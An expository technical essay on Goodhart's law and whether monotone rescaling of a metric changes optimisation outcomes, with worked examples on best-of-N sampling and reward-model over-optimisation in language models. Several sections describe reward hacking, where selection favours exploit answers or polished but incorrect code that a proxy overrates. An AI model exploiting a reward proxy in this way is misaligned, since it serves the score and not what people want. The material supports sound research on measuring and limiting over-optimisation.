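# Goodhart's law and monotone transformations: when rescaling a metric changes what optimising it produces

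## What it means to optimise a metric or a rescaled version of it

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a reliable guide once people use it as a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the remark about monetary policy in 1975, and people now also apply it to school examinations and the training of artificial intelligence. A monotone transformation replaces every score with a new one so that higher scores stay higher. Taking square roots and squaring are both examples, provided that no score is negative.

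Suppose a training algorithm or an organisation maximises a score, and someone proposes first rescaling it in a way that keeps all the candidates in the same order, perhaps by compressing the highest scores. Does the optimiser still produce the same result? And if the score was a poor proxy for what people wanted, does the rescaling help?

V is the true objective, and U is the proxy, or metric, that someone measures and optimises in its place. For example, a school wants its pupils to learn (V) and measures their exam marks (U). The transform f is a strictly increasing function, so f(a) > f(b) whenever a > b. A weakly increasing function may have flat stretches, which turn some unequal scores into ties. An optimiser is invariant under f if it returns the same result for U and for f(U).

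### Picking one option for certain

The simplest optimiser takes the highest-scoring option from a list of options whose scores it knows. Rescaling the scores with a strictly increasing function doesn't change which option scores highest, and the proof takes two lines.

1. Let x* be an option with U(x*) ≥ U(x) for every x on the list. Since f keeps the order, f(U(x*)) ≥ f(U(x)) for every x, so x* also maximises f(U).
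2. If U(x) < U(x*), then f(U(x)) < f(U(x*)), so no option that lost under U can win under f(U).

Applying a strictly increasing function f to a metric U can change the maximum value but not which options reach it. In symbols, argmax f(U) = argmax U, where "argmax" means the option or options at which a function is highest. The equality can fail if f is only weakly increasing. For example, capping all scores at 10 makes an option that scored 12 tie with one that scored 50. The original best option is still among the top scorers, but the choice among them now depends on the tie-breaking rule.

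The argument applies to more than the top-scoring option. A cut-off of c on U admits the same options as a cut-off of f(c) on f(U). A candidate's quantile, meaning the share of candidates that score below it, also stays the same. So any rank-based procedure, meaning one that uses only the order of the scores, gives the same result under every strictly increasing f. But the proof concerns where a completed search ends, not how it gets there. A search that climbs in small steps and stops early may stop at different points under U and f(U), because the transform changes how steep the climb is.

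### Comparing averages

Many optimisers cannot know which score an action will produce, so they compare average scores. An optimiser choosing between a certain score of 50 and a coin flip that yields 0 or 110 will pick the flip, which averages 55. If every score is replaced by its square root, the certain option scores 7.07 and the flip yields 0 or 10.49, an average of 5.24, so the optimiser will pick the certain option. The rescaling reverses the decision even though the square root is strictly increasing and so keeps the outcomes in the same order.

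Transforming a score can change how high a sure score must be to beat a gamble. Suppose a fair coin flip gives a score of either 0 or 110. If we maximise the mean score, a sure score must exceed 55 to beat the flip. The threshold falls to 27.5 if we maximise the mean of the square root of the score, and rises to about 77.8 if we maximise the mean of its square. The thresholds differ because, for a score U and a transform f, the mean of f(U) generally does not equal f of the mean of U. The gap can be large when the scores are far apart.

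Some comparisons hold under every increasing f. For example, a flip between 60 and 110 always beats a sure 50, because even its worse outcome is higher. More generally, if one gamble is at least as likely as another to exceed any given score, it ranks at least as high under every increasing f. This condition is first-order stochastic dominance. Neither the original coin flip nor the sure 50 dominates the other, because the flip is more likely to exceed 100 but less likely to exceed 40.

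### Ordinal and cardinal scales

Economists distinguish between ordinal and cardinal scales. On an ordinal scale, such as finishing places in a race, only the order of the numbers carries information. On a cardinal scale, the sizes of the gaps also matter. For example, the step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is twice the step from 20 to 25, and this is still true in Fahrenheit. An ordinal scale is enough for picking a single option for certain, but averaging requires a cardinal scale.

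In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved the result that applies to the second case. Suppose a person can compare any two gambles, has no cycles in their preferences, and meets the conditions of continuity and independence. Then there is a function u, the person's utility, such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected u. Another function represents the same preferences in this way only if it equals au + b for some positive number a and some number b. This change is called a positive affine transform, and converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is an example.

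An affine transform aU + b with a > 0 keeps gambles in the same order by mean score, because its mean is a times the mean of U, plus b. Only affine transforms preserve the order of all gambles. To see why, let m be the lowest score and M the highest. Any score u in between equals the mean of a gamble that gives M with probability p = (u − m)/(M − m) and m otherwise, so a sure u and this gamble tie on U. For a transform f to preserve the tie, f(u) must equal p·f(M) + (1 − p)·f(m). Since p rises in a straight line with u, f(u) must change in a straight line too. If it doesn't, f reverses the order of some pair of gambles.

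Von Neumann and Morgenstern derive utilities from a person's choices among gambles, so the differences between those utilities have a meaning. Exam marks aren't derived this way, and nobody has shown that raising one pupil's mark from 50 to 60 is worth exactly as much as raising another's from 60 to 70. Anyone who averages raw marks assumes, perhaps without noticing, that these gains are equally valuable, and rescaling the marks nonlinearly first replaces that assumption with a different one.

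### Two claims about increasing functions

If f is strictly increasing and the outcome of each option is certain, f(U) is as good a target as U, however bad the proxy U is. If the option that scores highest on U is a fraud, it also scores highest on f(U). This equivalence only compares two versions of the proxy, so it doesn't show that U is an increasing function of the true goal V.

The second claim compares the proxy, U, with what people want, V. When it holds, the two-line proof applies again with V in the place of U, so the option with the highest U also has the highest V. Goodhart's law therefore doesn't affect a choice between options whose outcomes are certain. For example, a thermometer with misprinted numbers still identifies the hottest room in a house, as long as its column rises with the heat.

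People check a proxy on the cases they have, but optimisation then moves to cases they have never seen. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) formally distinguishes a positive correlation between proxy and target in some reference population, which is limited evidence of association, from the claim that the policy with the highest expected proxy has the highest expected target. The correlation does not establish that claim, so the proxy needs checking under the selection pressure it will guide. For example, if U rises with V up to a score of 100 and the optimiser can reach 1,000, the record below 100 does not establish whether U keeps rising above it.

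Even if a proxy U always increases with the true value V, optimising U is guaranteed to give the best choice only when the outcomes are certain. Suppose U is the square root of V everywhere, and treat the earlier coin flip as a choice between a sure V of 50 and an even chance of 0 or 110. The flip has the higher average V, but maximising average U selects the sure option, even though U ranks every individual outcome correctly.

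### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each tended to choose the monetary aggregate (a definition of money, such as cash plus certain bank deposits) that had shown the steadiest relation to national income in money terms. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a blog repost of his encyclopedia entry, Goodhart recalled that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the aggregates that banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in July 1975, he stated as a law that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He described the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The Reserve Bank of Australia published the conference papers in 1976.

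The version that most people quote came later, in *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 paper on audit in British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her sentence and Goodhart's both describe a measure losing its information, but neither implies that the true objective must get worse. Machine learning researchers often mean something stronger. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, for example, took the law in 2024 to predict that optimising an imperfect proxy beyond some critical point lowers performance on the true objective. Pushing the proxy past that point is called over-optimisation, and experimenters have measured it in language models. A related term, reward hacking, means scoring well on the proxy through behaviour that does not serve the true objective.

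Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, proposed that Goodhart's law covers at least four mechanisms. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives a simple model of each. Rescaling U affects the mechanisms differently.

**Regressional Goodhart** affects every inexact metric. If U equals V plus random noise, candidates with a very high U tend to have both a high V and lucky noise, so their V is lower than their score suggests. Rescaling U can correct this overestimate without changing which candidate is selected. For example, if V and the noise are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and the same variance, the best estimate of V is half of U. Halving is an increasing transform, so the candidate with the highest U also has the highest estimated V.

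That candidate is still a reasonable pick. The online essay *Constructing Goodhart* points out that when the noise is unrelated to V and roughly constant in size, optimising U more still improves V on average. This depends on how quickly extreme noise becomes rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential, and light-tailed otherwise. Human height is light-tailed, so the tallest person in a full stadium is not twice as tall as the next tallest. Wealth is heavy-tailed, so one spectator may own more than all the others together. If the noise in U is heavy-tailed and V is not, a very high U is more likely to come from extreme noise than from a very high V.

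El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that Goodhart's law depends critically on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong one, where it is harmful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) draws on their results to describe a benign regime too, in which the true goal has the heavier tail and optimisation remains useful. Applying a strictly increasing function f to the score does not help someone who picks the single highest score, because the same option, with the same large error, still ranks first. But it can change the tail of the score's distribution. The logarithm of a heavy-tailed score may well be light-tailed, which makes a real difference to an optimiser that works with averages.

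In **extremal** Goodhart, U tracks V among ordinary cases but not among extreme ones. The metric may rest on a simplified model, such as a straight line fitted where a curve hardly bends. Or conditions may change, as when the wind exceeds a gauge's design limit and the gauge begins to read too low. An optimiser that picks the top-scoring option will pick the same extreme option under U and under any strictly increasing f(U). A cap can help because it is only weakly increasing, so the score no longer favours more extreme options above it. Compressing the top of the scale can also help if the optimiser maximises an average score or weighs the score against the resources needed to raise it, because extreme options then add less to the score. Both remedies require someone to know roughly where U stops tracking V.

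In **causal Goodhart**, someone intervenes in a way that changes the relation between U and V. For example, a teacher who alters the grades in the register raises the metric without teaching students anything. The intervention need not be dishonest. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a planner who builds so many windmills in one area that they alter the wind, which invalidates the model that recommended the site. The transform f is applied to the metric after the intervention has affected it, so f cannot restore a relation that the intervention has broken, although it may change how much anyone gains by intervening.

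In the **adversarial** form of Goodhart's law, people with goals of their own respond to the metric. In a well-known story that may be a legend, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. If rewards depend only on rank, a schemer's best strategy is the same under U and f(U). If rewards grow with the score, rescaling changes how much a schemer gains by cheating. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning*, modelled people who manipulate the inputs to a prediction formula at a cost to themselves. Each input has a slope, which measures how strongly the prediction responds to it. With quadratic costs, the resulting bias is proportional to the sum of the squared slopes. Doubling every slope therefore quadruples the bias and doubles it relative to the enlarged scores. Even a positive affine transform can matter, because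 the cost of cheating stays on the old scale.

### When maximising a proxy does harm

Optimising a proxy that differs from the true objective doesn't always lower the true objective. Alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong argues this in *All I know is Goodhart* with the example of a nail factory. Let the true objective V be the number of true nails, and the proxy U the number of straight pieces of metal. As a powerful optimiser of U gains control over the world's metal, U keeps rising and V collapses. Now suppose the true objective were V′ = 2U − V instead. V′ differs from U by exactly as much as V does, but in the opposite direction, so it rises faster than U as V collapses.

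So a gap between U and V does not by itself make a proxy dangerous. Expecting V to fall requires further knowledge of what people value. Armstrong argues that, without that knowledge, an agent that thinks errors in either direction are equally likely should keep maximising U, because the possible errors cancel out. V′ is an odd thing to want, but there are less contrived cases. If U is the logarithm of V, for example, raising U also raises V, and faster.

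Armstrong notes that the error V − U makes sense only once both functions have a fixed scale. If each is known only up to a positive affine transformation, "the error" is a family of functions. The theorems about the tail of the discrepancy also depend on the scale, because rescaling U changes its discrepancy from V and may change the tail of that discrepancy, even though all choices between certain outcomes stay the same.

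*Constructing Goodhart* attributes falls in V to trade-offs, again using nails as the example. The economic value of a factory's output depends on the number, size and strength of its nails. Buying machines affects only the number, so a count of nails is a good guide to buying machines. Shrinking the mould increases the number but reduces the size, so the count can mislead. Even then, a factory with an absurdly large mould would gain from shrinking it. *Constructing Goodhart* argues that harm is nevertheless common because managers quickly make all the improvements that involve no trade-off. Real organisations therefore tend to be Pareto-optimal, meaning that one indicator can rise only if another falls. Pushing one indicator up from there lowers others, though it may still help for a while if the factory had been making too few nails and putting too much effort into each.

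The philosopher Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) gives exact conditions under which this kind of reasoning holds. It uses a model from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) that describes the world by a list of features, each with a minimum value. A cost function limits what is feasible, and every increase in a feature uses up some of the budget. The proxy responds to only some of the features. Under these assumptions, maximising the proxy drives every unmeasured feature to its minimum. If an unmeasured feature were above its minimum, lowering it would free up budget to increase a measured feature, which would raise the proxy further.

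Neth's example has two non-negative features, x and y, and the constraint 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The true objective is x + y and the proxy is x alone. The best feasible point has x and y both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Maximising the proxy leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a total of 4.25. Whether this counts as harm depends on the starting point. It is a clear loss from (3, 3), where the total is 6, but a small gain from (2, 2), where the total is 4, even though y falls to zero.

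Two conditions capture the difference:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every feasible state that maximises V, at least one unmeasured feature is above its floor. Maximising the proxy then never reaches the best state, though it may still improve on the present one.
- *Actual Balance*: some unmeasured feature is above its floor today, and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves the world worse off than it was.

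The example satisfies Minimal Balance from either starting point, but Actual Balance only from (3, 3). Neth prefers these conditions to Compactness, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed. Compactness requires that the feasible states above any given level of V form a closed and bounded set when one ignores the floors, which rules out any V with a lower limit. Applying an S-shaped function that flattens out at both ends to V therefore makes Compactness fail, without changing the order of the states or the damage. Actual Balance still holds after any strictly increasing transform of V, and Minimal Balance still holds after any change that leaves the best states best.

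Those results concern the scale of V. The argmax proof covers the scale of U. Because f(U) has the same maximisers as U, the unmeasured features end at the same floors and the loss is identical. Neth's main analysis leaves out uncertainty and describes only the long run, so it does not show what happens when an optimiser averages over outcomes or stops early.

Stopping optimisation early can help a good deal. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) contains a formal result that a sufficiently capable agent maximising an expected proxy brings about catastrophe, unless the proxy carries an astronomical number of bits of information about the true reward. A companion result, called Goldilocks' Law, is that for any modest number of bits there is a proxy with which a sufficiently limited agent does better than the present level. A fixed, strictly increasing f is reversible, so rescaling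 a proxy with it does not change the number of bits the proxy carries about V. Any protection that rescaling gives must therefore come from changing how the optimiser behaves.

### The three-answer example

Language models are a simple example. A language model answers a question by sampling one of many possible answers, each with some probability. To steer it, developers often train a second model, called a reward model, that learns from human comparisons of answers to give each answer a numerical score, U. The base model is the language model before any optimisation for U.

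Suppose the base model's answers to a question fall into three kinds. Most are ordinary, a tenth are good, and one in a thousand is an exploit, an answer that people would dislike but that the reward model scores very highly. The numbers below are invented. The last column shows a strictly increasing transform that leaves scores up to 2 unchanged and compresses higher scores.

| Kind of answer | Share of the base model's answers | True objective V | Proxy U | Rescaled proxy f(U) |
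|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 10% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Exploit | 0.1% | −1 | 20 | 3 |

Among 99.9% of the base model's answers, U is an increasing function of V, and a modest sample might contain no exceptions. Over all the answers, the correlation between U and V is about 0.60. After the transform it is about 0.97, which makes the proxy look much better, but the highest-scoring answer is still the exploit.

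The transform does change decisions that involve averages. Consider a choice between a sure good answer and a gamble that produces an exploit with probability p and an ordinary answer otherwise. The gamble has an expected score of 20p on U, against 2 for the good answer, so it wins when p exceeds 1/10. Its expected score on f(U) is 3p, again against 2, so it wins only when p exceeds 2/3. The gamble is worse for V at every value of p.

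Developers often use a KL penalty to stop a language model from drifting too far from its base model during training to raise its score. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a new model with probabilities π(x) and a base model with probabilities π₀(x), it is the sum over all answers x of π(x) ln(π(x)/π₀(x)). The divergence is zero if the model has not changed. If the model produces only good answers, in the same proportions among themselves as before, the divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3. If it does the same with exploits, the divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9, because exploits were much rarer in the base model. Training then maximises the average of U, minus β times the divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

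With such a penalty, adding a constant to every score still doesn't change the result, but multiplying the scores by a constant can. If U becomes 10U and β stays the same, the optimiser behaves as if β had been divided by 10 instead. So a positive affine transform, which doesn't change the result in von Neumann and Morgenstern's setting, can change it here unless β is multiplied by the same factor as U.

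## Picking the best of N answers by score

Best-of-N is a simple way to get better answers from a language model without training it further. A program samples N answers to the same question from the base model, a reward model scores each one, and the program returns the answer with the highest score. OpenAI reported in a blog post on the method's mathematics that the best of 64 answers outperformed reinforcement learning in WebGPT, a system that answers questions by browsing the web. One possible reason is that the model could visit many more websites over 64 attempts. The drawback is that the model has to write N answers to deliver one.

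The program has all N scores when it chooses, so the two-line proof from the previous section applies. The scores don't affect which answers are drawn, and the program picks the same answer from any given batch whether it ranks by U or f(U). Best-of-N therefore returns each possible answer with the same probability under both. The transform can differ between questions, because the program only compares answers to the same question. Variational best-of-N, which trains a model to imitate these selections, has the same target under U and f(U).

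Taking the logarithm of the scores, or squashing them with an S-shaped curve, therefore cannot reduce reward hacking in best-of-N. A cap doesn't help either unless it creates ties. In the three-answer example, a cap of 10 lowers the exploits' score from 20 to 10, and they still rank first. Someone who knows the score at which exploits begin could set a cap of 2, which makes exploits tie with good answers. If the program breaks ties at random, it returns an exploit at most 1% of the time, however large N is. Rounding can also create ties by accident. For example, a computer that stores numbers to about seven digits calculates the logistic function as 1 at both 20 and 30.

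### The three-answer example with more and more draws

Let V(N) be the average true value of the answer that best-of-N returns. In the three-answer example, an exploit wins whenever the batch contains at least one, which has probability 1 − 0.999^N. An ordinary answer wins only if all N answers are ordinary, with probability 0.899^N. In all other cases a good answer wins. Since these outcomes are worth −1, 0 and 1,

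V(N) = (0.999^N − 0.899^N) − (1 − 0.999^N) = 2(0.999^N) − 0.899^N − 1.

| N | Good answer wins | Exploit wins | V(N) | Average U | Average f(U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 64.5% | 1.0% | 0.64 | 1.49 | 1.32 |
| 38 | 94.5% | 3.7% | 0.91 | 2.64 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 90.5% | 9.5% | 0.81 | 3.71 | 2.10 |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 63.2% | −0.26 | 13.38 | 2.63 |

The true value peaks at N = 38, and from N = 599 onwards best-of-N does worse than a single draw. The transform changes only the last column, and users get the same answers with either score. Between N = 38 and N = 1,000, the average of U rises about fivefold while the average of f(U) rises by less than a third, so a developer who watches the rescaled score sees a much smaller rise.

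### Why only the top of the ranking matters

A short formula gives V(N) for any reward model. Assume that no two answers tie, and replace each score by its quantile u. A random answer is equally likely to fall at any quantile, so it falls below u with probability u. All N answers fall below u with probability u^N, and the derivative of this, N u^(N−1), is the probability density of the winner's quantile. Now let Q(u) be the average true value of the answers at quantile u. Averaging Q over the winner's possible quantiles gives

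V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du.

This formula uses only the quantiles of the scores, so applying a strictly increasing f to the scores changes neither Q nor V(N). In the three-answer example, Q is 0 up to u = 0.899, 1 from there up to u = 0.999, and −1 above that. The integral then reproduces the formula for V(N).

As N grows, the density N u^(N−1) of the winner's quantile u concentrates near 1. The average quantile is N/(N + 1), and for large N the winner comes from the top 1/N of the distribution about 63% of the time. At N = 64, 47% of winners come from the top 1%. A reward model can therefore do well on a benchmark that averages over all answers and still fail on the few answers that best-of-N returns.

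The same formula limits the damage a rare fault can do at small N. If only the top fraction δ of answers change in true value, V(N) changes by at most the range of V times 1 − (1 − δ)^N, a factor of roughly Nδ when Nδ is small. In the three-answer example, δ is 0.001 and the range of V is 2. If the exploits were as valuable as good answers, V(N) would be 0.02 higher at N = 10 and 1.26 higher at N = 1,000.

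Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, a preprint from October, also derive the value of one more draw:

V(N + 1) − V(N) = ∫ u^N (1 − u) dQ(u).

An extra answer matters only if it scores higher than the best of the first N. For any quantile u, the current best is below u with probability u^N and the new answer is above u with probability 1 − u, so the new answer lifts the best score across u with probability u^N(1 − u). Multiplying this probability by the change in Q at u gives the expected effect on Q. In the three-answer example, Q rises by 1 at u = 0.899 and falls by 2 at u = 0.999, so one more draw adds 0.101 × 0.899^N and subtracts 0.002 × 0.999^N. The gain exceeds the loss up to N = 37, so V(N) peaks at N = 38.

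If Q never falls, no part of this integral is negative, so more draws never lower V(N). Gui and colleagues also prove that V(N) cannot have more turning points than Q. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V(N) never rises again once it has started to fall, so one can stop at the first extra draw that doesn't raise V(N).

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, had earlier used the same quantile approach and stated a stronger theorem, that for any bounded, non-negative true reward, V(N) either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. This can fail when Q turns more than once. For example, let Q be 0 below u = 0.5, 1 up to 0.9, 0 up to 0.999 and 1 above that. Then V(N) rises from 0.40 at N = 1 to 0.61 at N = 3, falls to 0.05 at N = 50 and recovers to 0.63 at N = 1,000. Averages over many questions could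 also turn more than once if easy and hard questions peak at different quantiles.

### Measurements of over-optimisation

The best-known measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised against a proxy and tracked the gold score, which plays the role of V.

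To compare amounts of optimisation, they used the KL divergence between the selected answers and the base model. For best-of-N it is

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

This follows because the winner's quantile u has density N u^(N−1) and the base model's quantiles have density 1, so the divergence is the average of ln(N u^(N−1)) over winners. The average of ln u over winners is −1/N. The divergence grows slowly, from 5.9 at N = 1,000 to 10.0 at N = 60,000. It doesn't depend on the scores, so rescaling them doesn't change it. The formula assumes no ties and overstates the divergence when many answers tie. In the three-answer example at N = 1,000, the true divergence is about 4.6 if all answers of the same kind tie.

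Gao and colleagues found that the gold score under best-of-N follows the curve d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. The score rises to a peak at d = a/(2b), then declines. They chose this form using data up to N = 1,000 and tested it at values up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so they could be optimised further before the gold score fell. More training data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

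After the experiments, Gao and colleagues recalibrated the proxies by multiplying their scores by a constant, which they noted "does not affect BoN at all". They attribute most of the decline in the gold score to extremal Goodhart, because the score would have kept rising if U were V plus independent, normally distributed noise. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and then keep giving longer answers higher scores after extra length stops helping. The experiments don't measure any gap between the gold model's scores and what people want.

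In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how the peak gold score reached by best-of-N depends on the amount of proxy training data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new questions, with up to 8,192 answers to each. The peak grew roughly with the square root of ln M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, against 80.3% for the square root of M. But ln M itself explained 99.0%, so the exact form remains uncertain.

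Aouad and colleagues support the curve with a model in which true rewards are normally distributed. In that model, the possible gain depends on the smaller of the KL divergence and roughly ln M, where M is the number of comparisons. Since the KL divergence of best-of-N grows like ln N, this suggests increasing N roughly in proportion to M. With more answers than that, the reward model has too little information to tell the best ones apart.

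### Which errors make more draws harmful

Whether Q starts to fall depends on how the reward model errs. Gui and colleagues first consider the case where U is V plus an independent error, and V is bounded. A very high score can come from a high V or a large error. An answer with a higher V needs a smaller error to reach the same score, so whether Q falls depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

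If the error is normally distributed (Gaussian), larger errors become rarer at an accelerating rate. An error of two standard deviations is 4.5 times rarer than an error of one, but an error of five is 90 times rarer than an error of four. An extreme score is therefore much more likely to come from a high V than from a large error, so Q rises towards the highest possible V and more draws always help.

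A Laplace distribution falls off exponentially, so each extra unit makes an error rarer by the same factor, and Q levels off as N grows. Suppose half of all answers are correct, a correct answer adds 1 to the score, and each extra unit makes an error e (about 2.7) times rarer. Among the very highest scores, the share of correct answers settles at 73%, and drawing more answers won't raise it further.

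When errors are heavy-tailed, the benefit of selection can disappear entirely. For a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, an error of 101 is only about 4% rarer than an error of 100, so an extreme score is almost no evidence about V. As N grows, V(N) eventually returns to the base model's average, which is the same as picking an answer at random.

Picking the highest-scoring of N answers can do worse than picking at random if the score's error is larger on bad answers. Suppose good answers have V = 1 and an error with standard deviation 1, while bad answers have V = 0 and an error with standard deviation 2. A score of 10 is nine standard deviations above the mean for a good answer but only five for a bad one, so nearly all answers with such scores are bad. For large N, V(N) therefore falls below the average V of a random draw, even though both errors are Gaussian.

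An increasing transform can turn a light-tailed score into a heavy-tailed one without changing which answer best-of-N picks. Suppose that U is V plus Gaussian error, and replace it by e^U. The new score is heavy-tailed, yet best-of-N keeps improving as N grows, because the ranking is the same. These results about heavy-tailed error don't apply to e^U, because they assume that the error is added to V, and on the new scale it multiplies the score instead. A heavy-tailed score therefore doesn't prove that more draws will hurt, and if they do, taking the score's logarithm won't help. The scale does matter under a KL penalty, for which Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved theorems about heavy-tailed error in 2024.

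### Tests on simulated and real answers

Gui and colleagues checked the theory in 162 simulated settings, which combine three distributions of V, nine kinds of error and six levels of correlation between U and V. Each setting contains 20,000 batches of 512 answers. In 54 of the settings, V is spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73. V(N) fell significantly in 24 of these, exactly those with the four heaviest-tailed errors. With Gaussian error V(N) rose throughout, and with Laplace error it never fell significantly.

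A higher correlation delayed the fall but did not prevent it. With the heaviest-tailed error, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from N = 12 to N = 32. Errors with only slightly heavy tails caused no fall within 512 draws, although the theory predicts one at some larger N. No test with a limited number of answers can rule out a later decline, because a fault in a small enough fraction of answers barely changes the tested part of the curve.

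In twelve further cells, the size of the Gaussian error depended on V. When better answers had larger errors, V(N) was highest at 512 draws in all six cells. When worse answers had larger errors, V(N) fell significantly in four of six. The largest fall was 1.94. Since V cannot exceed 1.73, V(N) in that cell must have ended below zero, the average for a random answer.

To test real answers, Gui and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model write 256 solutions to each of 500 problems from the MATH-500 benchmark and 1,319 easier school problems. Four reward models scored each set of solutions with and without the questions, giving 16 combinations, and accuracy clearly declined in only one. When Tulu-3 8B scored the MATH-500 solutions without the questions, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and fell by 6.0 percentage points by N = 256 (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8). The top 1% of solutions by this score were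 correct less often than average, as the theory requires.

The decline may have come from an unusual format rather than the missing question. Removing the question also made the solution appear as a message from the user instead of a reply from the assistant. When the researchers kept the normal format and replaced the question with a placeholder, the decline shrank to 0.8 points, with an interval that included zero. The result is therefore weak evidence about how reward models behave in normal use.

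The broadest test used public collections of answers from four language models to five sets of tasks, with 32 answers to each question. Thirteen trained reward models scored the answers, for 65 combinations of reward model and task set. In six of these, the top eighth of answers by score was correct less often than the average answer. All six involved MBPP+, a set of Python programming tasks.

In one case accuracy peaked at N = 2 and then fell by 5.9 points. In three others it fell significantly from the second draw onwards, by 7.6 to 17.1 points. The incorrect programs near the top of the ranking looked more polished than other incorrect programs. They were about 13% longer, and more of them were valid code with documentation. The results depended on which language model wrote the answers. One reward model's top choices were better than average on programs by Llama 3 8B but worse than average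 on programs by Claude 3 Haiku. The language models in these collections date from 2024, so failures may be more or less common with current systems.

### Drawing fewer answers

Rescaling can't prevent these declines in best-of-N, but a smaller N can. Finding a good N is hard without knowing V for every answer. Gui and colleagues split each set of questions in two and checked the answers to one half for correctness. If the top-scoring eighth of those answers was worse than average, they capped N at the value that worked best on that half. Otherwise they kept N = 32. They then measured the effect on the other half and repeated this with the halves swapped.

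On the six combinations with a faulty top eighth, the cap raised accuracy by 9.2 points on questions not used to choose it. Over all 65 combinations the gain was 0.9 points, because most reward models didn't need a cap. Checking the top of the ranking predicted very well where a cap would help, but the proxy's overall ranking accuracy did almost as well, and the difference was not significant. The spread of the highest scores, which does depend on the scale, was a poor predictor.

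Khalaf and colleagues offer another way to choose N with HedgeTune, an algorithm that uses a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores to find where the true reward peaks. They also propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of answers and returns the top scorer. Developers can adjust the average number of draws more finely than N, which must be a whole number. Best-of-Poisson still selects by rank alone, so it gives the same result for U and f(U).

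### Choosing at random, with better odds for higher scores

Soft best-of-N draws N answers and returns one at random, choosing answer x with probability proportional to e^(U(x)/β), where U(x) is the answer's score. It almost always returns the top scorer when β is close to zero, and it chooses nearly uniformly among the N answers when β is very large. For large N, the method approximates the best possible trade-off between a high average U and a KL penalty of strength β.

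Soft best-of-N is not invariant to monotone transformations of the score. As under a KL penalty, multiplying the scores by a constant has the same effect as changing β, but a nonlinear transformation changes the odds of selecting one answer over another in a way that no choice of β can undo.

In the three-answer example, a typical batch of 1,000 has 899 ordinary answers, 100 good ones and one exploit. If β is 0.5 and answers are scored with U, the exploit is e^36 times as likely to win as any particular good answer, so it is practically certain to win. With f(U), the exploit wins 6% of the time and a good answer wins 81% of the time. Even when β is chosen separately for each score to maximise average V in this batch, that average is about 0.11 with U and 0.76 with f(U).

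Compression helps here because the top-scoring answer is an exploit. If it were an unusually good answer, compression would reduce its chance of being picked from near certainty to 6%. So someone who compresses the scores is assuming that the highest ones are unreliable.

Replacing each score by its quantile before computing the weights makes the soft method invariant. Gui and colleagues tested such a version, and it did about as well as their cap on N. In the three-answer example, it raises the best average V from 0.11 to about 0.90 in a large batch, provided that answers of the same kind differ slightly in score. Khalaf and colleagues make a similar replacement in their theory by assuming that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which they consider nearly harmless. It is harmless for ordinary best-of-N, but it changes the distribution of answers from soft best-of-N, as the example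 shows.

### Penalties on rare answers

Other methods limit how far selection can favour answers that the base model rarely gives. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-N gets worse once N passes a critical level, and that under realistic conditions even the best choice of N can fall short of the best achievable result. Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, uses a chi-squared penalty, which grows with the square of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one. They prove that this method's performance doesn't decline as N grows. On a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose and then fell under best-of-N but did not fall under their method.

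With a chi-squared penalty, an answer's probability relative to the base model grows linearly, not exponentially, with its score above some threshold, so a single extreme score has much less influence. In the three-answer example with unlimited draws, the best penalty setting gives an average V of 0.82 with U and 0.97 with f(U). Rescaling the score still changes the result, but far less than it does for soft best-of-N.

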